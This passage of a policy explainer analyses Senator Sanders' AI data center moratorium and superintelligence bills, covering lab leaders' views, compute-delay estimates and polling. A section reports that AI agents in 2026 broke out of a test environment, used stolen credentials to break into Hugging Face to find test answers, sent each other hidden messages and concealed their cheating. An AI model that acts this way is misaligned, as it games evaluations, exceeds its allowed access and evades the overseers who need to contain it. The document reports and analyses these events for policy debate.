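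The bill leaves out the remark and quotes a more useful statement from 2023, in which Altman wrote that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination" to develop superintelligence safely. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

The 2023 pause letter itself called on governments to act, but only if "such a pause cannot be enacted quickly". Sanders misdescribed this in his speech, telling reporters that the signers had called on governments after the laboratories failed to pause, as if they had made a second appeal. The written announcement from his office is correct on this point.

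The mistake is minor, since the laboratories did not pause and the condition was met. The signers' wish for the pause to "include all key actors" is more important. Musk, the signer whom Sanders named, announced his own AI company four months later.

The findings in the Senate bill also quote a more recent appeal, in which Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. That prohibition fits Sanders' fears better than the bill's moratorium on AI data centers does.

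### A pause if everyone pauses

The laboratory heads expressed most of their support for slowing down at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to stop developing bigger models so that regulation and society could catch up. He said, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

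The condition was part of Chang's question, but Hassabis insists on it too. In another conversation at Davos, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good, "but that would require some coordination".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside him and agreed. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said he expected AI to be better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years and wished Hassabis's estimate of five to ten were right. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

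Neither man can therefore be counted as a supporter of the bill, but their answers support one part of the sponsors' case. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the same prisoner's dilemma that Hassabis later spoke of at Stanford. A national law would solve the domestic part of that problem, since Google could slow down knowing that Anthropic had to as well, but it could not solve the foreign part.

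To address foreign competition, Amodei proposed that the United States stop selling chips to China. The remaining contest would then be "between me and Demis", he said, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. The bill is surprisingly similar. It combines a limit on American companies with a ban on chip exports, but its ban would also cover most allies, while Amodei would aim his at rivals.

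Six months later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

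For the sponsors, the most useful part of the statement is its admission that the tools to verify a slowdown don't exist. The laboratory heads made their support depend on a verified slowdown by everyone, so until somebody builds those tools, their condition is in practice a refusal. A government that waited for that condition to be met would have no plan if the danger arrived first.

### The models that escaped in 2026

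When Sanders spoke in March, his evidence that companies could lose control of AI was mostly expert warnings and odd behavior in experiments, but he has much better evidence now.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the just-released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had broken out of a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

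More than 1,000 agents (copies of the models working on tasks by themselves) took part. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes tens of thousands of secret messages among them, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI did not notice for nearly two weeks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and told each other they were violating their instructions. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own systems and reported similar escapes.

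These events are strong evidence that companies can't reliably contain the models they already have, but weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a better test score, not power over people, and a company of ordinary size stopped them. But nobody told the models to seek internet access or steal passwords, which should worry a skeptic. They did so because it helped with a trivial goal, and the argument for existential risk predicts the same behavior on a larger scale.

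The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development has also grown. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People still direct the work, so this is not yet full recursive self-improvement, but it is a measurable step towards it.

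Some of the people doing this work are frightened. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal statement that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present path. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Meta is still competing to develop AI, so Wang presumably thinks some constraints would be enough to keep control.

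### Reasons for doubt

Amodei and Hassabis accept that the danger is real but reject the view that disaster is likely whatever people do. At Davos, Amodei said that people could learn to control AI properly through science. One method, which his company helped to pioneer, is to examine the numbers inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. Hassabis called safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". But both men added that a race might not leave enough time.

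Other skeptics doubt that a more intelligent machine would want control. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence itself. The July break-in is a problem for this argument, because the agents had no animal urges and gained access they were not supposed to have because it was useful. LeCun also thinks that language models are a poor route to human-level AI, but that view has become harder to defend as the models have improved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the company's new Astra model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

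Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it do, which organizations can limit with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs. Hugging Face did catch the intruders, but OpenAI failed to keep its models inside the test environment even though it had strong reasons to. These methods work only if people apply them well, which a company in a hurry may not do.

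Axios reports that some people who want the public to pay attention to AI's smaller, present-day harms see talk of extinction as a kind of advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. That may be true of some executives, but it explains very little about why employees ask Congress to ban what they are building, or why OpenAI disclosed a security failure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged early in the year that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving at relevant skills. The July events show that temporary escapes are possible, but they don't overturn that judgment, since OpenAI got its models back. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction still differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and no experiment seems likely to settle the question soon.

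### Why a ban on buildings might slow AI

The sponsors' remedy depends on a real link from data centers to compute and from compute to more capable AI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan showed that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its makers use more compute. The error is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much compute reduces it by about 11 percent. Such reductions have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

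Companies also need compute to test new ideas and to run the AI agents that now help their researchers. Amodei named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as parts of the self-improvement loop that AI can't necessarily speed up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, had already made it harder to scale up AI quickly. Hassabis said that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

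Construction is also much easier to police than research. A large data center needs land, permits, thousands of construction workers and a grid connection big enough for a city, and anyone with satellite pictures can watch it go up, even without understanding AI. A better training method is a few pages of text that an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere.

But the inspector would learn little about the risks to human survival. The bill's quarterly reports would cover each site's noise, wastewater and cooling chemicals, but not how many chips it has or which models its operators train there. Its energy use would allow a rough estimate of its computing power, but would not show whether the chips were running models that answer customers' questions or models that design their successors.

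### What a halt would leave running

Existing data centers would stay open, and a company could shift their chips from serving customers to training. A company that went from using 30 percent of its compute for training to 60 percent would double its training compute without buying anything. Customers would complain, but a company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept that.

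Better software would let the same chips do more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware, which a halt would keep out of American data centers. Even if software alone cut the cost only sixfold, after a year a company could run six times as many copies of today's best AI researcher on the chips it already has.

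A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a halt might delay stronger models. According to Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The calculation assumes that:

- without a halt, a leading company's compute would also grow 2.5-fold a year;
- the halt stops that growth at once, including any new chips in old buildings;
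- better methods make each chip three times as effective for training every year, close to an estimate that Epoch published in 2024;
- every equal multiplication of effective compute (chips times software) brings an equal amount of progress.

In a normal year, effective compute would grow 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold. Under the halt it would grow threefold. Because progress depends on multiplication, the comparison uses logarithms:

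- normal progress made during a 12-month halt = 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 6.5 months;
- delay = 12 − 6.5 = 5.5 months.

A two-year halt would thus delay stronger models by about 11 months. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| What happens in the first year | Growth under the halt | Growth without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves threefold either way | 3× | 7.5× | 5.5 months |
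| Lack of chips for experiments cuts software gains to twofold | 2× | 7.5× | 7.9 months |
| AI-assisted research raises software gains to sixfold either way | 6× | 15× | 4.1 months |
| Software improves threefold, and the company doubles the share of its chips used for training | 6× | 7.5× | 1.3 months |

The estimate of 1.3 months is discouraging for the sponsors, but a company can double its training share only once or twice, so a longer halt would have more effect. The 4.1-month figure also matters because METR's finding gives it some support. A construction halt gains less time as AI research comes to depend more on AI and less on new chips, which is when people worried about self-improvement would want more time.

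All of these numbers could be badly wrong. Progress may depend more on a few new ideas than on steady growth in computing power, and Epoch's figure covers worldwide chip sales, while the bill would halt only American construction. Still, it seems more plausible that each year of the halt would delay AI progress by several months than that it would stop progress entirely or have no effect.

The calculation also assumes that "upgrading", which the bill leaves undefined, includes putting new chips in existing halls. If a court decided that it meant only enlarging a building or its power supply, and new chips did three times as much work per kilowatt, a company could triple its compute by replacing the chips in its existing halls. That is more than a normal year's growth. This possibility is realistic, since Epoch AI found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026)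 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than chip sales, largely because of newer chips. A sentence in the bill saying that upgrading includes replacing chips could close this gap.

A halt might also increase the risk later. Chip factories abroad would keep working, and companies could stockpile chips or reserve future production. Once Congress ended the moratorium, they could install several years' worth of chips in a short time. AI might then advance suddenly just as an inexperienced regulator was approving its first models.

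A delay could still be useful. Five months could be enough time to repair a weak test environment or for a safety team to finish an important study, though it is a short time for Congress.

### People who share the fear and want something else

Some of the people most afraid of AI would find the bill far too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predates the bill, calls for an international treaty that would ban research into more efficient AI and forbid anyone to hold more than a small number of advanced chips, perhaps as few as eight, without monitoring. The moratorium would not limit that research and would leave companies with hundreds of thousands of unmonitored chips each.

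Even on this view, there is a case for the bill as a first step. It would set a precedent for Congress to give up some economic growth to lower the risk of extinction, and a later law could go further. But voters might see half-built data centers standing idle, assume Congress had dealt with the problem, and lose interest in the chips still running.

Hassabis, whose worry is less extreme, would regulate the models instead. In July he proposed a watchdog led by the United States and funded by the industry, similar to the private body that polices Wall Street. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models before release for up to 30 days of testing for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the American market, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for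 U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

His plan resembles the bill's first condition for lifting the moratorium, federal approval of AI products before release, but it would not halt construction. Neither would have covered the more capable of the two systems that broke into Hugging Face, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the danger is that a system escapes its makers, that danger begins during training and internal use.

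Amodei has faced criticism from the other direction. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* asks why his policy proposals are "so timid" if he believes extreme danger is near, and argues that the mismatch makes his warnings easy to dismiss as hype. The same criticism would not apply to Sanders after August.

### Sanders turns to the models themselves

On August 10 Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, whose companies had all reported escapes, and asked them to stop developing AI. The letter doesn't mention data centers. It quotes the companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk without strong enough safeguards, and Sanders wrote that this moment had come.

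Sanders was more certain than the evidence allowed. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed OpenAI's critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. The letter also cites the first use of AI to create new viruses, which is a different danger because a person would still have to decide to use such a virus as a weapon. But it was fair of him to hold the companies to their word, and the letter avoids the main weakness of the March bill by addressing development directly. He ends by threatening that the Senate would act if the companies did not. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* describes such a measure as unlikely to pass in the existing Congress.

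On September 3 he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They unveiled the bill on September 23, with endorsements from several employees of AI companies, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

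| | Moratorium bill, March | Superintelligence bill, September |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence for good, and advanced AI development for a time |
| Training stronger models on existing chips | Allowed | Banned during the pause |
| Models that a company uses only internally | Allowed | Covered |
| How the halt or pause ends | Congress passes laws on every lifting condition and expressly ends it | A new federal department sets safety rules and a review process |
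| Penalties | No fine | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | Ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | International agreements, work with allies and export controls |

The September bill addresses the danger Sanders describes much more directly, and its pause would be easier to end because a department can write safety rules without first settling policy on wages, water and electricity bills.

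The bill's definitions are its weak point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence, and Brockman thinks OpenAI may have built one. A permanent ban on such systems would go well beyond the superintelligence named in the summary's title.

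Reason, a libertarian magazine, finds a similar problem in the full text. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their description the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Sanders might accept that result, but the bill needs votes from members of Congress who want to stop only the next generation of AI, and they would not accept it.

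Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The bill would still need to define the term, which the September text uses once without explaining. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix one line of training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that lets a thousand agents design its next model overnight, so Congress would have to draw a line between them.

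A training ban would be harder to enforce than the moratorium. New buildings are easy to see, but from outside a data center, a banned training run looks like running a model for customers, because the same chips draw about the same power. To know what companies were computing, the new department would need inspectors inside the data centers or monitoring equipment attached to the chips. It would also need a complete list of sites, which the March bill's quarterly reports would provide if Congress added a count of the chips.

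## Whether the arguments are stronger together

By September Sanders had a separate bill on superintelligence, but he kept using all the arguments together to campaign for the March bill. Omaar suspected that the sponsors had chosen the remedy before the reasons for it. Some on the left also have doubts. When Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, asked the critic Holly Jean Buck whether moratoriums were "slopulism", low-effort populism that gratifies anger without making policy, she answered, "I think, sometimes?"

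A list of fears can still add up to a good argument, depending on what the remedy would do about each of them.

| Harm | Would a halt reduce it directly? | Would the lifting conditions address it? | Would a narrower rule do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | No, though it might delay some losses | Yes on paper, but no law can prevent all displacement | Partly, such as a tax on automation to help workers |
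| Children's attachment to AI | No | Probably, through federal approval | Yes, such as age checks and crisis protocols |
| Surveillance | Only where it needs a lot of compute | Partly, since approval comes before an agency uses the product | Yes, by limiting what agencies may record and connect |
| Deepfakes | No | Barely, since free tools already exist | Partly, within the First Amendment |
| Electricity bills | Yes in PJM, but it could raise bills elsewhere | Yes | Mostly, if data centers also bring new supply |
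| Water | Yes for new sites, no for existing ones | Yes for new sites | Yes, mostly through local limits |
| Climate | Yes, by preventing new gas plants | Yes for new sites | Largely, by requiring new clean power |
| Industry money in politics | No, and it might increase | No | Partly, within the First Amendment |
| Existential risk | No, though it might delay stronger models by some months | Partly, but approval before release misses models used internally | Not a rule for data centers, since the danger lies in the models |

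Narrower rules could address much of the harm that a halt would directly reduce. Concern about human survival makes the sponsors' case urgent, but a construction halt seems like the natural remedy because of the harms near the building site.

### What joining adds, and what it hides

Nobody can measure these harms on a single scale, but invented numbers show how the combination works. Suppose a halt costs the country 9 units. It prevents harm worth 4 units on electricity bills, 1 on water, 4 on climate, 2 on jobs and 3 on human survival, after allowing for the chance that each harm is exaggerated or that the halt fails to prevent it:

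- no harm justifies the halt alone, since the largest is worth 4;
- together they are worth 14, which is more than the cost;
- if a critic disproves any one of them, the others are still worth at least 10.

Correcting the 267 percent figure therefore doesn't refute the case for the bill, but the arguments are less independent than adding them together suggests. The arguments about jobs and survival both depend on the moratorium slowing AI down. If companies could keep improving their models on the chips they already have, both would be much weaker.

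The sum also compares the halt with doing nothing. Suppose that narrower rules could prevent 80 percent of the harm from bills, water and emissions at little cost. The halt then gets credit only for the remaining 20 percent:

- (4 + 1 + 4) × 0.2 + 2 + 3 = 6.8, which is less than 9.

The halt's benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks, even though nobody has disproved any of the harms. The sponsors can fairly reply that the narrower rules shouldn't count until Congress passes them. But someone who values the survival benefit at 30 instead of 3 would want the halt whether or not those rules pass, even without the argument about electricity bills.

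Combining the harms makes the halt easier to justify but harder to end. The bill sets roughly seven conditions for lifting it. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of passing in a given Congress, the chance of all seven passing would be 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. Congress would probably bargain over them as a package. That could improve the odds, since a promise of union jobs might win votes for a safety rule, but the package could also fail because every condition has its own opponents.

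The moratorium's supporters would leave at different times. If Congress stopped data centers from raising household bills, people who had joined because of their bills would have little reason to stay, even though the existential risk from AI would be unchanged. How much this matters depends on how many supporters joined because of their bills.

### What the polls asked

Sanders told the Senate on June 22 that a moratorium had the support of "the overwhelming majority of the American people", according to the Congressional Record. He cited a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 63 percent supported a national moratorium on new AI data centers for at least a year. Support was 67 percent among Democrats, 66 percent among independents and 58 percent among Republicans. He also cited a Gallup finding that 71 percent opposed building AI data centers in their own area.

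Gallup asked about data centers in people's own areas, not about a moratorium. A person can oppose a data center next door and still want the country to build them elsewhere. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* explains that Gallup copied the question from one about local nuclear plants, which 53 percent opposed in the same survey.

Other surveys did ask about a halt. Heatmap commissioned one. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, ran another, which Axios described in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported on a state poll by the firm DHM. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, asked voters to choose between a moratorium and rules.

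| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Building AI data centers in the respondent's area | 71% opposed |
| Heatmap | May 15–28 | A nationwide halt to new construction | 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans in favor |
| Data for Progress | By June 22 | A national moratorium of at least a year | 63% in favor |
| Milltown Partners | By June 22 | A moratorium on new construction | 49% in favor, 16% opposed |
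| ARI | July 17–19 | "Clear rules" or a moratorium | 57% preferred clear rules |
| DHM, Oregon only | By August 4 | Temporarily blocking construction | 66% in favor |

A majority of voters, or close to one, support a halt when a poll offers no specific alternative. When ARI offered "transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills" instead, most voters chose that. The alternative was worded attractively, and the result might have been different if the moratorium had been described as favorably. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* (2026) found in June that most voters didn't want Congress involved, though they could choose only between federal legislation and leaving the matter to states and towns.

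Supporting a one-year pause is also different from supporting the bill, which has no time limit. "Overwhelming" was too strong a word, but Sanders had good reason to tell the Senate that a moratorium was no longer a radical idea.

The trend in local opposition is clearer than its level. Heatmap has asked the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, about 43 percent supported a nearby data center and 42 percent opposed it, but by August 2026 three-quarters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The level varies a lot with the question's wording. In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center found 49 percent opposed, at about the time Gallup found 71 percent. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter chose that answer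 in its summer survey.

### The reasons people give

In April Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent each for water and energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, about a fifth the local quality of life, and a similar share higher costs. Only 14 percent cited AI itself, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. That group would include people worried about jobs or privacy, so the share worried about extinction must be smaller still.

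Voters' answers to prompted questions are a little more favorable to the sponsors. In the Milltown survey, 67 percent pointed to rising energy bills, but 59 percent also complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, according to Fortune (2026). Four-fifths of the voters in ARI's survey agreed that large technology companies have too much power over the communities where they build. Sanders' complaint that a few billionaires are making everyone's decisions seems to connect the issues for voters much better than his warnings about human survival do.

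Not wanting a data center next door explains less of the support for a moratorium than it seems to. In the Milltown survey, 49 percent of people supported a moratorium, while 34 percent opposed a data center near their home. Only 8 percent of opponents knew of one nearby.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) provides the best evidence that fear of AI is not behind the recent growth in opposition. Opposition rose by 12 points, to 61 percent, between the spring survey and one that ended on July 19. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at around 40 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at about two-thirds. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centers almost as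 often (60 percent against 64).

Most of the summer survey took place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so fear of AI may have grown since. Even before the disclosure, 89 percent of people in the Oregon poll wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models, compared with 66 percent who wanted to block data center construction. A politician concerned about human survival could therefore ask for what the danger requires and win more support than by asking to halt construction, at least in Oregon.

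Several surveys suggest that solving the local problems would win many people over. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), from a group that campaigns for clean energy, found that voters supported data centers running on clean energy by 25 points, though it dates from around the start of February, before most of the rise in opposition. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that 61 percent wanted Congress to turn the technology companies' pledge on electricity costs into binding law. Third Way, a center-left think tank, found that 43 percent supported building data centers with clear rules on paying for water and power, while 41 percent opposed building them. All three groups prefer conditions to a ban and wrote their questions accordingly, but the results agree with the reasons people gave Gallup unprompted.

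### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics of Sanders worry that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

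Headlines about AI catastrophe made study participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. Sanders can apparently talk about extinction and deepfakes in one speech without making listeners less worried about deepfakes.

The experiments measured concern just after people had read a few headlines. They did not test whether an extinction warning makes a listener more or less willing to support a halt on data centers, which is what the sponsors would need to know. Congress also has limited time for hearings and votes, so the issues could still compete for that time even if they don't compete for people's concern.

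Facts about electricity use don't seem to change people's opinions much either. Researchers at Caltech gave survey participants different descriptions of a data center's monthly electricity use, one of which compared it to that of 100,000 homes, as the March news conference had. More than 60 percent opposed a local data center whichever description they read, probably because most had already made up their minds.

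### Towns and states

In March, Sanders' office counted more than 100 local communities with their own moratoriums. In his June speech he said "more than 50", even though moratoriums had continued to spread. Both figures can be true, but the lower one probably came from a different list. Caltech has counted bans, almost all short-term, in over 50 counties, including 12 in Michigan and 11 in North Carolina. A list of counties will be shorter than a list of towns if several towns in one county have acted. Caltech's count supports the June figure, and the March figure is plausible but harder to confirm.

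Sanders also said in June that the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed moratoriums. He did not mention that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed her state's bill. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that she did so in April. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had not yet acted on her state's bill and had called the matter "a local decision for municipalities". She changed her mind in July, and New York became the first state to pause permits for new data centers. The pause lasts one year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Texas has also paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg center.

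His figure of 75 projects worth $130 billion, blocked or delayed in three months, comes from the research firm Data Center Watch, according to Fortune (2026). Caltech researchers found at least 88 cancellations since 2021, which suggests that many of the 75 were probably delayed rather than cancelled.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in the November 3 midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and supported some restriction or ban in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, close to the 20 megawatts in Sanders' bill, and others banned data centers outright. Residents of these places already cared enough to put the question on the ballot, so the results are weak evidence about the country as a whole. *Data centers were on the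 ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI as the voters' concerns.

More state halts may follow. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses, and that the incoming governor of Texas had demanded one until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. A local or state halt can do a good deal about wells, noise and some electricity bills, but almost nothing about existential risk, because a company can train the same model in another state. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues for a federal moratorium on the grounds that projects move to places with weaker rules.

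### Who joined, and why

Ocasio-Cortez's bill had nine cosponsors when she introduced it in June. By late August, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed 15 of the House's 435 members as sponsors, including her. All 15 were Democrats.

The most powerful supporter of a national halt was Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who came out for a moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill. He wanted it to last until Congress could ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills" (Pallone's office, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). A month later he said he would first try to pass rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and would keep the moratorium as a threat. Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that half a dozen towns in his district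 had recently stopped or rejected data centers.

Pallone's version would end when the local problems did. In August, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a statewide halt that would end under the same condition. He would exempt projects that don't raise water or power bills, don't pollute and don't rely on secret agreements. His conditions resemble the bill's rules for individual sites, but they don't include its requirement for federal approval of AI products.

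A few Republicans have also supported some form of moratorium. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, and complained about data centers' tax breaks and demands on utilities. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further after the midterms and asked his party to pass a national moratorium before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He had already introduced a bill with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, to keep data centers from raising household bills. He is also the Republican ally closest to Sanders on the danger of losing control of AI, since he opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But he asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", a question more about companies' responsibility than about human survival.

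Food & Water Watch, whose case is based on energy and water, hosted the House Democrats' event on November 17. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, pollution and health. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts said that the "alarm bells are flashing" and that the White House was asleep "when it comes to AI", but the Times Republican report does not quote him saying what the danger was.

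Even Ocasio-Cortez now often leaves out the argument about human survival. When she defended New York's halt in committee in July, she talked about cancer, cracked foundations, polluted water, secrecy by local officials and the millions of people who could lose their jobs, according to her office. Sanders has persuaded far more people to support a moratorium than to cite his main reason for it.

Allies don't have to share every reason for a halt. If enough members of Congress voted for one because of concerns about electricity, it would slow AI just as much as if they had voted from fear of extinction. Their reasons would matter later, when Congress decided when to end it.

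### After January

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the moratorium in both chambers and collect cosponsors again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to propose something similar but finds it "unclear how much steam it will gain" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

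The new bill would have supporters in more powerful positions. Pallone is in line to replace Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, as chair of Energy and Commerce. Guthrie was still firmly against a halt on November 18, according to Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*. McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for bringing bills to the floor, and he wants members to get a vote on a moratorium (NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming*).

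Democratic leaders are much less keen on a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries said in the summer that it was "not a position that I've articulated at this moment". Chuck Schumer told union leaders that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their share but had not said "Don't build data centers". Kathy Castor of Florida, the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee, opposes a halt. Some Democrats prefer other remedies, such as Representative Ro Khanna's resolution on data centers. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presents the resolution as a rival to Ocasio-Cortez's bill.

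The votes are not there in any case. President Trump, who wants to "let Data Reign", would almost certainly veto a moratorium. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats could all vote for it and still fall short:

- overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than they have;
- it takes 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have;
- even ending debate in the Senate takes 60, or four Republicans.

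A law on electricity costs has much better prospects than a moratorium. The House overwhelmingly passed the Ratepayer Protection Act this year, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The bill would require states to consider charging large power users the full cost of new plants and lines, but states could decide not to. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reports that Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition support the bill or its approach. Trump had said he would sign it, but Senate Democrats blocked it after Schumer called it "toothless".

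Democrats have stronger bills ready. One would make data centers of at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. Another, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would keep new data centers of 20 megawatts or more off the grid, so they would have to supply their own power. If Congress passed either bill, Pallone would get much of what he sought by threatening a moratorium. Sanders would then have to defend his moratorium mainly as a way to protect jobs and human survival, where its effect is least certain.
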